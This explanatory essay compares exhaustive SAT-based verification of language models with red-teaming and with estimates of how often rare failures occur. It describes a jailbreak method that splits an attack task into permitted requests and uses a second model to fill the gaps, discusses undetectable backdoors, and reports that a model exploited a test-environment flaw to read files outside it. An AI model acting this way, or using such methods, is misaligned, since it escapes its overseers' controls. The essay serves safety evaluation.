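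Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, trained a 2-billion-parameter version of BitNet on 4 trillion *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. It averaged 54.2 points on 16 benchmarks, close to the 55.2 of the best ordinary model in the comparison, and used less than a sixth of that model's memory. Searchable image classifiers lost far more accuracy on colour photographs, but their *activations*, the values passed between layers, had only one bit each, compared with eight in BitNet.

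### A formula with trillions of variables

One can estimate the size of BitNet's Boolean circuit from its layer sizes. Hugging Face's *BitNet* documentation lists 30 layers with a width of 2,560. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part with a width of 6,912. The attention part has 16.4 million weights. The feed-forward part has 53.1 million if it consists of three matrices, an assumption consistent with the stated total of about 2 billion weights.

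Each ternary weight adds an eight-bit activation to a total, subtracts it, or drops it. This arithmetic uses *full adders*, groups of five gates that each take three bits and output their sum as two bits. Each adder therefore reduces the number of bits by one. Adding n eight-bit numbers starts with 8n bits and ends with a total about 20 bits long, so it takes roughly 8n adders, or about 40 gates per weight.

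| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ternary weights | 30 × (16.4 million + 53.1 million) | 2.08 billion |
| Gates per weight | 8 adders × 5 gates | 40 |
| Gates per token | 2.08 billion × 40 | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Gates for a 100-token prompt | 100 × 8.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10¹² |

This gate count is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It treats every weight as non-zero, and if a third of them are zero, the count falls by a third. It also leaves out the output layer, the steps that rescale activations, and the multiplications in attention. If those multiplications use eight-bit numbers, they add about 4% for a 100-token prompt, but with the model's full context of 4,096 tokens, they would need more gates than all the ternary weights.

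The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits, and extra clauses must rule out the 2,816 unused codes. A 100-token prompt therefore has 1,700 free bits and about 10⁵¹¹ possible values.

Baluta and colleagues' largest formulas for counting had about 3.5 million variables. Yang and colleagues note that even a binarized network with a few hundred neurons can produce a formula that large. With one variable per gate, the BitNet formula would have 2.4 million times as many. Encoding each full adder more compactly, with two new variables and 14 clauses, reduces the total to 3.3 trillion variables. Storing those clauses would still take about 670 terabytes. The SAT Competition's rules, given in *Competition Tracks*, allow a main-track solver 32 gigabytes, about a twenty-thousandth of that.

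Reducing the activations to one bit would cut the adders per weight from eight to one, but the circuit would still have about 10¹⁰ gates per token. Most of the gap comes from the number of weights.

### Size and difficulty

A large formula isn't always hard to solve. If an attacker can choose only the last token of a prompt, the circuit is still enormous, but there are just 128,256 inputs to try. BitNet takes 29 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, so testing every choice would take about an hour and require no solver. With two free tokens, it would take 15 years, and with three, nearly two million years.

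A much smaller formula can be impossible to solve in practice. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers takes about 6 million gates, not many more than the number of variables in the largest formulas for counting. Running that circuit backwards means finding the two factors of a 2,048-bit number, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do this. Language models also multiply unknown numbers in their attention layers, although each number is short.

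The size of the formula sets a minimum time for each step of the search. If a solver sets 10 million variables per second, it needs more than nine days to work through all the gates for one complete prompt. BitNet itself processes the same prompt in about three seconds. To make up for this difference, clause learning would have to rule out a very large number of prompts at a time, and the solver cannot learn a clause until it reaches a conflict.

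### Rescaling, attention and sampling

In a binarized classifier, the scaling constants are fixed after training, so they are included in each neuron's whole-number bound. BitNet instead computes a new scale for each token from its largest activation. For example, activations of 0.5 and 2 become 32 and 127. If the second rises to 4, the first becomes 16, even though it is still 0.5 before scaling. One large activation can therefore change the scaled values of all the others, and the circuit has to divide by a number that depends on the input.

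Attention adds further arithmetic. According to *LLMPi* (2025), one-bit language models replace most multiplications with additions, but attention needs higher precision to maintain performance. Attention multiplies activations by each other, so training doesn't fix either factor. It also uses exponentials to weight each earlier token. Programs normally do these steps in floating point, and a proof would hold only for a circuit that reproduces the rounding and order of additions of one program on one kind of chip.

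The model also generates its reply one token at a time. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the formula needs another copy of the network for every token it covers. A 100-token prompt with a 200-token reply would take about 2.5 × 10¹³ gates. If the forbidden reply is a particular text, the problem is simpler, because the formula can include that text as input and require each of its tokens to have the highest score at its position.

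Many services choose each token at random, giving more likely tokens a higher chance. Under plain random sampling, nearly any text has a small chance of following any prompt, so almost every prompt would count as a harmful input. Assuming that the model always picks the most likely token avoids this problem, but then the proof doesn't cover the random version that people use.

One could also treat the random numbers as part of the input. At 32 bits per token, a 200-token reply adds 6,400 free bits, nearly four times as many as the prompt has. The solver could then return a harmless-looking prompt together with a random draw that will practically never occur. A better question is whether some prompt leads to the forbidden reply in at least 1% of draws, but that requires counting the draws for each prompt while searching over prompts, which a single SAT query of manageable size can't do.

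### No formula for harmful text

Some forbidden behaviours of a language model are easy to define in terms of bits. Examples are a reply that contains a certain password, or a command that deletes files without a confirmation code. The existing theory defines forbidden behaviour with either linear inequalities or logical formulas about individual bits. Nobody has written "instructions that would help someone build a weapon" in either form. A list of banned words is a formula, but a reply can convey the same instructions without using those words.

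One substitute is a second network trained to recognise harmful text. This classifier can be compiled into the same circuit, and the solver can then search for a prompt whose reply the classifier flags. The solver's answers are exact about what the classifier flags, even where the classifier is wrong about what is harmful.

A toy example shows how this can go wrong in both directions. Suppose a reply has three bits and is really harmful if at least two of them are 1. The classifier flags every reply that starts with 1, so it judges six of the eight possible replies correctly. The language model can write only three of those eight replies.

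| Reply | Really harmful? | Flagged? | Can the model write it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | No | No | Yes |
| 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 011 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 001, 010 | No | No | No |
| 101, 110, 111 | Yes | Yes | No |

The solver returns a prompt that leads to 100, a harmless reply that the classifier labels harmful. After blocking clauses rule out every prompt that leads to 100, the solver returns UNSAT. The search was complete, but it found only this false alarm and missed the harmful reply 011.

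At full scale, there are far more mistakes to find. A classifier that judged 99.99% of all 100-token texts correctly would still misjudge about 10⁵⁰⁷ of them. Most of those are gibberish, and the search does not select for readable text. Shi and colleagues' digit classifier classified any image as a 0 if three particular pixels were white, and a harm classifier would probably have similar weaknesses.

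Requiring two classifiers to agree, or requiring the reply to resemble ordinary language, reduces false alarms, but either condition adds another network that the solver can fool. Jia and Rinard's solver still found many images that fooled two digit classifiers in the same way.

False alarms matter less when searching for harmful replies, because a person can read each result and discard the mistakes. A proof of safety needs a classifier that never misses harmful text. Making the classifier flag anything remotely suspicious brings it closer to this, but then the model can almost certainly write something that gets flagged, and the solver won't return UNSAT.

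### What the complexity results rule out

The difficulty of verifying a network can depend on exactly what an attacker is allowed to change. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies attacks that cover a rectangle of an image. If the attacker can choose each covered pixel separately, deciding whether the class can change is NP-complete. If all the covered pixels must have the same colour, a fast algorithm solves the problem.

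This is because each neuron in the first layer then has a total of the form mc + q, where m and q are constants, so its output changes at most once as c increases. In the paper's example, the image has six pixels, four of them covered, and the first layer has two neurons with totals 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, whose outputs change at c = −1 and c = −1.5. These two values divide the real numbers into three intervals, and nothing in the network changes within an interval, so three runs cover every real number c. A first layer with 200 neurons needs at most 201 runs for each position of the rectangle, however many layers follow.

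The practical gain is small for ordinary grey images, since trying all 256 shades is about as quick. The hardness result also relies on a large rectangle, and the proof uses one that covers the whole image. But the comparison shows that the same network can be easy or hard to check depending on how much of the input can vary independently, and in a prompt every token can.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines ReLU networks that use several bits per value. If the network has a fixed precision, finding a harmful input is NP-complete, as it is for networks with exact fractions. This holds for both linear conditions and conditions on individual bits. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed harmful input by running the network on it.

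The earlier PSPACE-hardness result for multi-bit networks concerns a different case, in which the problem is stated as a full-precision network and the number of bits to use. A bit count of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but it allows values that are a million bits long, so writing down a harmful input may take far more space than stating the problem. Alsmann and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete when the conditions concern individual bits and the arithmetic is fixed-point. It stays NP-complete with linear conditions.

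BitNet's activations are fixed at eight bits, so the harder case doesn't apply. By the same reasoning, the search for a single harmful prompt should be in NP, provided that the prompt and reply are limited in length and the model doesn't choose tokens at random. Finding a trigger pattern is probably harder, as Wurm's theorem shows it is for ReLU networks.

These results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, unless P = NP, and they show that using fewer bits doesn't make the worst case easy. They leave open whether trained networks are among the hard cases. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that exact tools for quantized networks are feasible without fundamentally more computation than existing tools need. That is encouraging for small networks, but this kind of analysis ignores fixed factors, even one as large as a million.

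Cryptography gives a reason to expect that some planted backdoors will be hard to find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors would escape every efficient detection method, even one with full access to the weights. The result is purely theoretical and doesn't contradict the completeness of a SAT solver, which could still find such a backdoor given practically unlimited time.

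### Faster solvers

SAT solvers do keep improving. In the 2025 competition, as Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, the best sequential solver solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The best parallel solver managed 337 within 1,000 seconds. The research group SAtRes, which develops the parallel solver Mallob, gives the winning scores for 2026 in SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026):

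| Track | Cores | Seconds per formula | Formulas solved by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 1 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 301 |

The formulas change every year, so the lower numbers don't mean that solvers got worse. The last two rows are more informative because the same program, mallob-quick, produced both. With 25 times as many cores and a fifth of the time, it could use five times as much computation in total, but it solved only one more formula. Extra hardware mainly gets answers sooner, and it won't close a millionfold gap by itself.

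Size is already a problem in these competitions. Several runs in 2025 crashed at around 20 gigabytes of memory because the formula or the proof was too large. Certificates also require extra work. SAtRes entered one version of Mallob that checks its proof while it runs and one that doesn't, and the version with checking performed much worse. The group has since presented a format that lets many cores write and check one proof together. Any UNSAT verdict on a language model would need such a format.

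AI now also writes and improves SAT solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of five solvers from 2024 and let them rewrite it over 70 rounds, using only the 2024 formulas for feedback. The best resulting solver solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, while the top two human-designed solvers solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The agents also produced four versions whose answers or proofs failed checks and eleven that crashed on some formulas, but automatic tests removed all of them.

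Other projects have had AI rewrite smaller parts of a solver. In Sun's AutoSAT project, solvers with AI-written search rules beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas and the much stronger Kissat on four. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) first split a solver into separate modules, because the AI's changes tended to be poor without that structure.

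The tools have improved quickly since then. *Sundance* (2026), which describes an SMT solver for checking programs, reports that AI was little help to the solver's developers in 2025 beyond answering questions and writing routine code. From about March 2026 it became much more useful, and it helped them find some optimizations for the solver's arithmetic. The 2026 SAT competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which could not win the regular prizes.

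Solving 4% more competition formulas is an achievement, but it's a tiny step towards solving a formula with trillions of variables. Solvers built for one kind of formula, as MiniSatCS was for binarized networks, seem more promising. Coding agents could make specialized SAT solvers much easier to build, and *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests how well they can write them.

A specialized solver for BitNet would have to work with sums of eight-bit numbers directly, without helper variables. The ternary layers produce 683,520 numbers per token. With eight bits for each number, a 100-token prompt would need about 550 million variables. That is about 160 times as many as the largest formulas for counting had, a much smaller gap than a factor of a million.

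Deduction is the harder problem. Each sum has thousands of terms, and while many of them are undecided, the sum can take almost any value, so the solver can deduce little from it. In the small BNNs, training fixed this by removing most of the weights and keeping the bounds low. Nobody has shown that a language model trained in a similar way would still work well.

### Proofs written by AI

An AI could also write the proof itself. AI can already write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software, work that has traditionally taken experts a long time.

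A mathematician or an AI can write a proof that uses a general statement to replace millions of the small deductions a SAT solver would make. A checker can verify either kind of proof, so readers don't need to trust its author.

Ordinary software is easier to prove safe than a network, though. Programmers usually have a reason why their code should be safe, such as a check that keeps an index within the bounds of an array, and the proof can follow that reason. Two billion trained weights come with no such explanation. An AI would have to discover why the network never shows the forbidden behaviour and express that reason in a form short enough to check. It would also need a precise definition of that behaviour, comparable to "no memory errors" for software.

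Programmers can fix a bug and then prove the corrected code safe, but retraining a language model rarely removes a behaviour completely. If even one harmful prompt remains, no AI, however capable, can validly prove the model safe.

AI could still build the tools. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent write a complete SMT solver for a basic logic of equations and functions, with no human-written code. The solver was competitive on standard benchmarks and could produce proofs for the proof checker Lean. In March 2026, the agent still seemed unable to add full proof output for every UNSAT verdict, but AI has improved quickly since then, so this limit may not last long.

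### Checking a part of the model

The remaining option is to check something smaller than the whole model. A neuron with 2,560 eight-bit inputs takes about 100,000 gates, so a formula with 3.5 million variables could hold 34 of the 13,824 neurons in one feed-forward part, for a single token.

If a solver proves that no inputs to those 34 neurons can produce a certain combination of outputs, the proof holds for the whole model. But if it finds inputs that do, there may be no prompt that gives the neurons those inputs. So a search over a part is sound for the whole model but not complete. It's useful only if someone can also show that the harmful reply requires that combination, which takes an understanding of the rest of the model.

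Interpretability researchers try to find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. They usually test a candidate by fixing everything outside it at constant values and checking whether the output stays about the same on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. They place a copy of the part beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a region.

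They also look for the smallest part that passes. Removing components one at a time can stop too early, as they show with a network that combines six components with XOR:

| Component | Value |
| --- | --- |
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ each |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0 |

The network's output is x₂, because the other terms cancel out. The part {v₁, v₂, v₃} also computes x₂, and removing any one of the three breaks it. But v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves v₁, which is enough. The number of queries needed to find a part from which no single component can be removed without breaking it may grow with the square of the network's size, and each query can be slow.

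The experiments used standard vision models from the verification literature. The parts they found came with proofs, whereas parts chosen from samples stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input. For a language model, the method has the same difficulty as searching a binarized copy, because the proof that the part matches the full model has to include the full model, so the largest query comes first. With α,β-CROWN, that proof covers small regions around chosen inputs, not every prompt.

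A component designed to be small avoids this problem. For example, a developer could place a filter in front of an action such as a payment, and build it as a logic gate network that reads a few dozen bits. Kresse and colleagues completed searches over all pairs of inputs for circuits of up to 900 gates, so a solver could plausibly cover every input to such a filter. The search could then prove that no payment above a set limit gets through, whatever the language model writes. This works only for harms that depend on those few bits, and only if every payment must pass through the filter.

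## What complete search adds to red-teaming

A harmful input may still exist even if red-teaming finds none. But when testers pick inputs at random, finding none at least limits how common harmful inputs can be.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers draw N inputs independently from some distribution and all of them turn out to be harmless. If a share p of the inputs in that distribution is harmful, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is exactly 5% when

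p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

After N trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. After a million clean trials, for example, they can say the rate is below about three in a million.

Finding very rare failures takes far more trials. If failures occur at a rate of 10⁻¹¹, testers can expect one in 10¹¹ trials, but they have only a 63% chance of seeing any. A 95% chance takes 3 × 10¹¹ trials. If a service answers a billion requests a day from the same distribution, its users will run into such a failure three or four times a year.

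The limit holds only for the distribution the testers used. Suppose a network produces harmful output exactly when 40 of its input bits match a trigger pattern. A uniformly random input matches with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so 10¹¹ random tests have only a 9% chance of including a harmful input. If the tests found none, the testers would correctly conclude that the rate of harmful inputs is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but an attacker who knows the pattern would succeed every time.

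The testers must also recognise every failure. If they notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N.

A targeted attack usually finds failures much faster, because it uses the result of each trial to choose the next one. Its trials therefore aren't random draws from a fixed distribution, so the 3/N limit doesn't apply.

### How much a gradient attack misses

Jia and Rinard ran a gradient attack and their exact solver on the same binarized networks, so they could measure how often the attack misses a harmful input. The attack took 100 steps from each test image. The table shows the results for their larger networks, with the last column calculated from the other three. An image is "vulnerable" if the network classifies it correctly but a harmful input exists within the limit.

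| Task and largest change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Correct under every allowed change | Vulnerable images the attack found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 34% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 45% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 54% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 69% |

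On digits with a change of 0.3, the attack missed a harmful input for about 1,030 of the 10,000 test images, so its robustness figure of 87.90% is more than ten percentage points too high. Testing more images would not have corrected this, because the sampling error is only about 0.6 points.

The gap was much wider when the attacker could make larger changes than the network had seen in training. A digit network trained against changes of 0.1 was 86.98% accurate when the attack could change each pixel by 0.3. The solver showed that the network classified only 40.14% of images correctly under every such change.

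An attack can rank two networks in the wrong order. With input changes limited to 0.1, accuracy under attack was 95.47% for the digit network trained against changes of 0.1 and 94.82% for one trained against changes of 0.3. The exact figures were 91.68% and 93.71%, so a developer relying on the attack would have picked the less robust network. The same reversal happened in three of the four such comparisons possible from Jia and Rinard's results.

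### Are binarized networks just hard to attack?

One objection is that these gaps are due more to how binarized networks work than to a weakness of attacks in general. A neuron that outputs one of two values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow. Attackers get around this by treating the neuron's output as if it changed smoothly, but this gives them the gradient of a slightly different network.

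Jia and Rinard found that the choice of this smooth substitute matters a lot. With a common substitute, a network for colour photographs scored 22.79% under attack but only 11.13% under exact search. They then trained another network with a substitute that they kept adjusting to make the attack as strong as possible, and it scored 24.69% under attack and 20.08% under exact search. The two networks were less than two points apart under attack, but the second was nearly twice as robust under exact search.

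Their comparison with real-valued networks gives some support to the objection. The next table shows how much the attack overstated robustness for the smaller networks, in percentage points. Three of the real-valued figures are ranges because the verifier timed out on some images.

| Task and largest change per pixel | Binarized | Real-valued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 14.3 | 10.4 to 11.4 |
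| Photographs, 2/255 | 7.6 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 5.7 | 4.0 to 6.5 |

The attack did worse on the binarized networks in at least three of the four cases. But it also missed many harmful inputs on the real-valued networks, especially on digits with a change of 0.3. Xiao and colleagues' attack on the real-valued networks may have been stronger or weaker than the one used on the binarized networks.

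Attacking binarized networks without gradients is a better test of the objection. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) first formulates the whole attack as an integer program, which finds the best possible attack if the solver finishes. For changes of 0.01 per pixel, solving the program took an average of 27 seconds on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds with layers of 200. With larger changes, most runs reached the time limit.

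They therefore designed a faster attack, IProp, which works backwards through the network one layer at a time:

1. It works out which outputs of the last hidden layer would most favour the wrong class.
2. It uses an integer-programming solver to find outputs of the previous layer that would produce as many of these as possible.
3. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the image.
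4. It runs the altered image through the real network and keeps the change only if it helps.

A small change to the image can rarely produce the whole ideal pattern, so IProp tries to correct only a few neurons in the last hidden layer at a time. Each of these smaller problems takes at most a few seconds to solve.

Khalil and colleagues tested IProp on 100 images each of digits and clothing, with three minutes per image. IProp changed the network's answer to the chosen wrong class more often than a gradient attack did for nearly all the networks and sizes of change they tried. The gradient attack hardly improved after the first 30 seconds, but running it for five seconds and then switching to IProp could raise the success rate substantially.

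The objection is partly right, because a stronger attack would probably have succeeded on some of the images that Jia and Rinard's attack missed. But IProp can also get stuck, and its failure to find a harmful input doesn't prove that the network is safe. Khalil and colleagues could tell that IProp came close to the best possible attack on small networks only because the full integer program had found that attack.

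### What an UNSAT verdict covers

An UNSAT result rules out every harmful input in the searched region, even one that random tests would almost never find, such as one that matches the 40-bit pattern above. The result also stays valid when someone invents a better attack, as long as the network doesn't change.

A proof that a region contains no harmful input does not cover inputs just outside that region. For the digit network trained against changes of 0.1, about half of the test images had both a valid proof at 0.1 and a harmful input within 0.3.

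The verdict also covers only the behaviour that the formula describes. A proof that small changes in brightness can't alter a digit's class doesn't rule out an error when someone tilts the page. Even a certified proof may not hold for the program that people run if the formula misdescribes the network.

Finally, the network is usually part of a larger system. Suppose a bank uses a digit network to read the amounts on cheques. If the program that cuts the image into digits drops the last one, the bank will pay out the wrong amount even though the network reads every remaining digit correctly.

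### What red-teaming covers

Red-teamers can test the whole system with realistic inputs and don't need a formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes this testing in practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced a newer version of the model.

Fable 5.1 has *classifiers*, separate programs that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers looked for *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around such safeguards.

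| Tester | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model in a session, eight runs per model | About as robust as the previous version, Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, four with the help of a second model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
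| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 pieces of vulnerable code and 200 questions | No working attacks, useful information for two of the questions |

Anthropic's attacker is a language model without safeguards. It gets feedback when the classifiers block it and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Its tasks have goals that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files.

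Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, which would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many tasks. It still doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. That caution is justified, because the testers chose their prompts and real attackers will choose others, so these tests can't establish an upper limit on the failure rate. If the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs had been random draws from ordinary use, finding no failures among them would put the rate below about 1 in 2,200.

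Red-teaming results can be used to estimate an upper limit on a particular attacker's success rate. Gray Swan's 200 questions included 100 that were clearly harmful, and its attacker got useful information for none of them. If those 100 are a fair sample of clearly harmful questions, this attacker would succeed on fewer than about 3% of such questions. A better attacker could succeed on many more.

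Trajectory Labs' four successes show why it helps to test more than single replies. The testers split each task into requests that the safeguards allow, such as writing a fix for a known flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. A weaker model then supplied the missing steps. No single reply contained a complete attack, so even a proof that Fable 5.1 never writes one in a single reply would have remained valid.

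The instructions given to a model also affect how often it fails. Anthropic tested how often its model responded harmlessly to harmful requests in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% with no added instructions and 99.53% with the instructions used in the company's own chat product, so the same network failed about 11 times as often without them. The stated margins of error, 0.73 and 0.08 percentage points, are far smaller than the difference between the two rates. They measure uncertainty for one set of requests in one setting, so they can't be used to predict the rate in another.

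Red-teaming can also reveal behaviour that nobody had put into a formula. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same network with looser safeguards, the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds and carrying out new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks, but the result depends on which attacks are in the set.

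The hardest failures to find by red-teaming are those that occur only in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes as a limitation that some context-dependent misbehaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Complete search would be most valuable for these failures, but language models are far too large for it.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

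Some methods try to estimate the rate of rare failures without observing them or searching every input. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) forecasts how risks grow as a model answers more queries. For each test query, it estimates the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities show how close the model came to the behaviour, even when an ordinary test would record only that it did not occur.

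For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries, 10⁻⁷ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest among 10 million will be about 10⁻³. Jones and colleagues extrapolate like this using *extreme-value distributions*, which describe how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size.

The forecast relies on the trend continuing. Jones and colleagues say future work could check how well the curve fits in each case and whether the test queries capture the rarest behaviour. They hope past queries will often resemble future ones. A planted backdoor would probably defeat the method, because a secret phrase can raise the elicitation probability from almost zero to almost one, and queries without the phrase would show no sign of this. For gradual risks, they suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use so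 that developers can anticipate problems.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a more precisely defined problem. Given a distribution of inputs and one target token, it estimates how often the model gives that token the highest score.

One approach is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the target token is more common and then corrects for the change. For instance, if an input that produces the token is 1,000 times as likely in the new distribution, each draw of it counts as a thousandth of a hit. But if the method finds no inputs that produce the token, its estimate is zero, even though the true probability may not be.

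Wu and Hilton therefore also try to estimate the probability without finding an example. They record the model's activations just before it scores the tokens and split each one into a part that points towards the target token and a part that contains everything else. They then combine every first part with every second part. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the thousand inputs did.

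This assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose the token appears only when both parts take unusual values, and each part does so once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the token appears once in 100 million inputs. If the unusual values always occur together, it appears once in 10,000, and if they never do, it never appears.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens and that the independence assumption tends to make estimates too high. Their alternative breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It gives each activation a score for how close it comes to producing the target token, and sets a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which means success:

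P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_{K−1})

At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and moves the copies at random without letting them drop below the threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. A thousand activations per stage may be enough to estimate the fraction that passes, whereas direct sampling would need about a billion inputs to expect a single hit.

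The random moves follow a simplified model of typical activations, so the estimate can be wrong if that model is wrong. An activation that passes every threshold may also not correspond to any real prompt.

Which method is best depends on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu measure the cost of estimating p when the true probability is q with

cost = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

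The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between penalizing underestimates and overestimates. If we ignore ε, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and almost five times the loss when α = 2.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the paper's method beat the independence method on language models with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied on a model with two. If underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the independence method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might prefer overestimates, since a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed danger.

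All three models are tiny, and the true probabilities in the tests were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These methods are still more promising for large language models than complete search, because they run the network instead of encoding it as a formula. But their estimates, like the 3/N limit, hold only for the chosen input distribution.

### Combining the methods on one component

Complete search and red-teaming work best together on a component small enough to search, like the payment filter in the previous section. Suppose the filter reads 60 bits, 16 for the amount and 44 for the recipient and the account's history.

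If the only rule were a spending limit, a programmer could write it by hand, and there would be no reason to train or search a network. A trained filter makes more sense if it also has to flag payments that look fraudulent. The developers may then want a guarantee such as "raising the amount never turns a refusal into an approval". This rule compares two payments, so checking each payment separately can't enforce it. Writing it as a formula takes two copies of the circuit, as in Kresse and colleagues' fairness queries.

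The developers could start with fast attacks, because these take little compute and any violation they find can go into the next round of training. The solver can help at this stage too, as it did with Jia and Rinard's photograph network.

Once the attacks stop finding violations, the solver can search the remaining inputs. There are 2⁶⁰ possible payments, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years. The solver may not finish either, since some of Kresse and colleagues' circuits with about 450 gates were already too hard. If it doesn't finish, the developers could try a smaller circuit or fewer input bits.

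Red-teamers would then attack everything around the filter. They might look for a way to pay without going through it, or to make the bits misdescribe the recipient. They might also split a $5,000 payment into ten of $500, much as Trajectory Labs split up its tasks. The filter could approve all ten without breaking the proven rule. The developers could then add the day's total to the input, write a new rule about it and run the solver again.

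After launch, random testing becomes useful again because the developers can sample real payments. If they audit 30,000 randomly chosen approvals and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 approvals are wrong, at least until customers or attackers change their behaviour.
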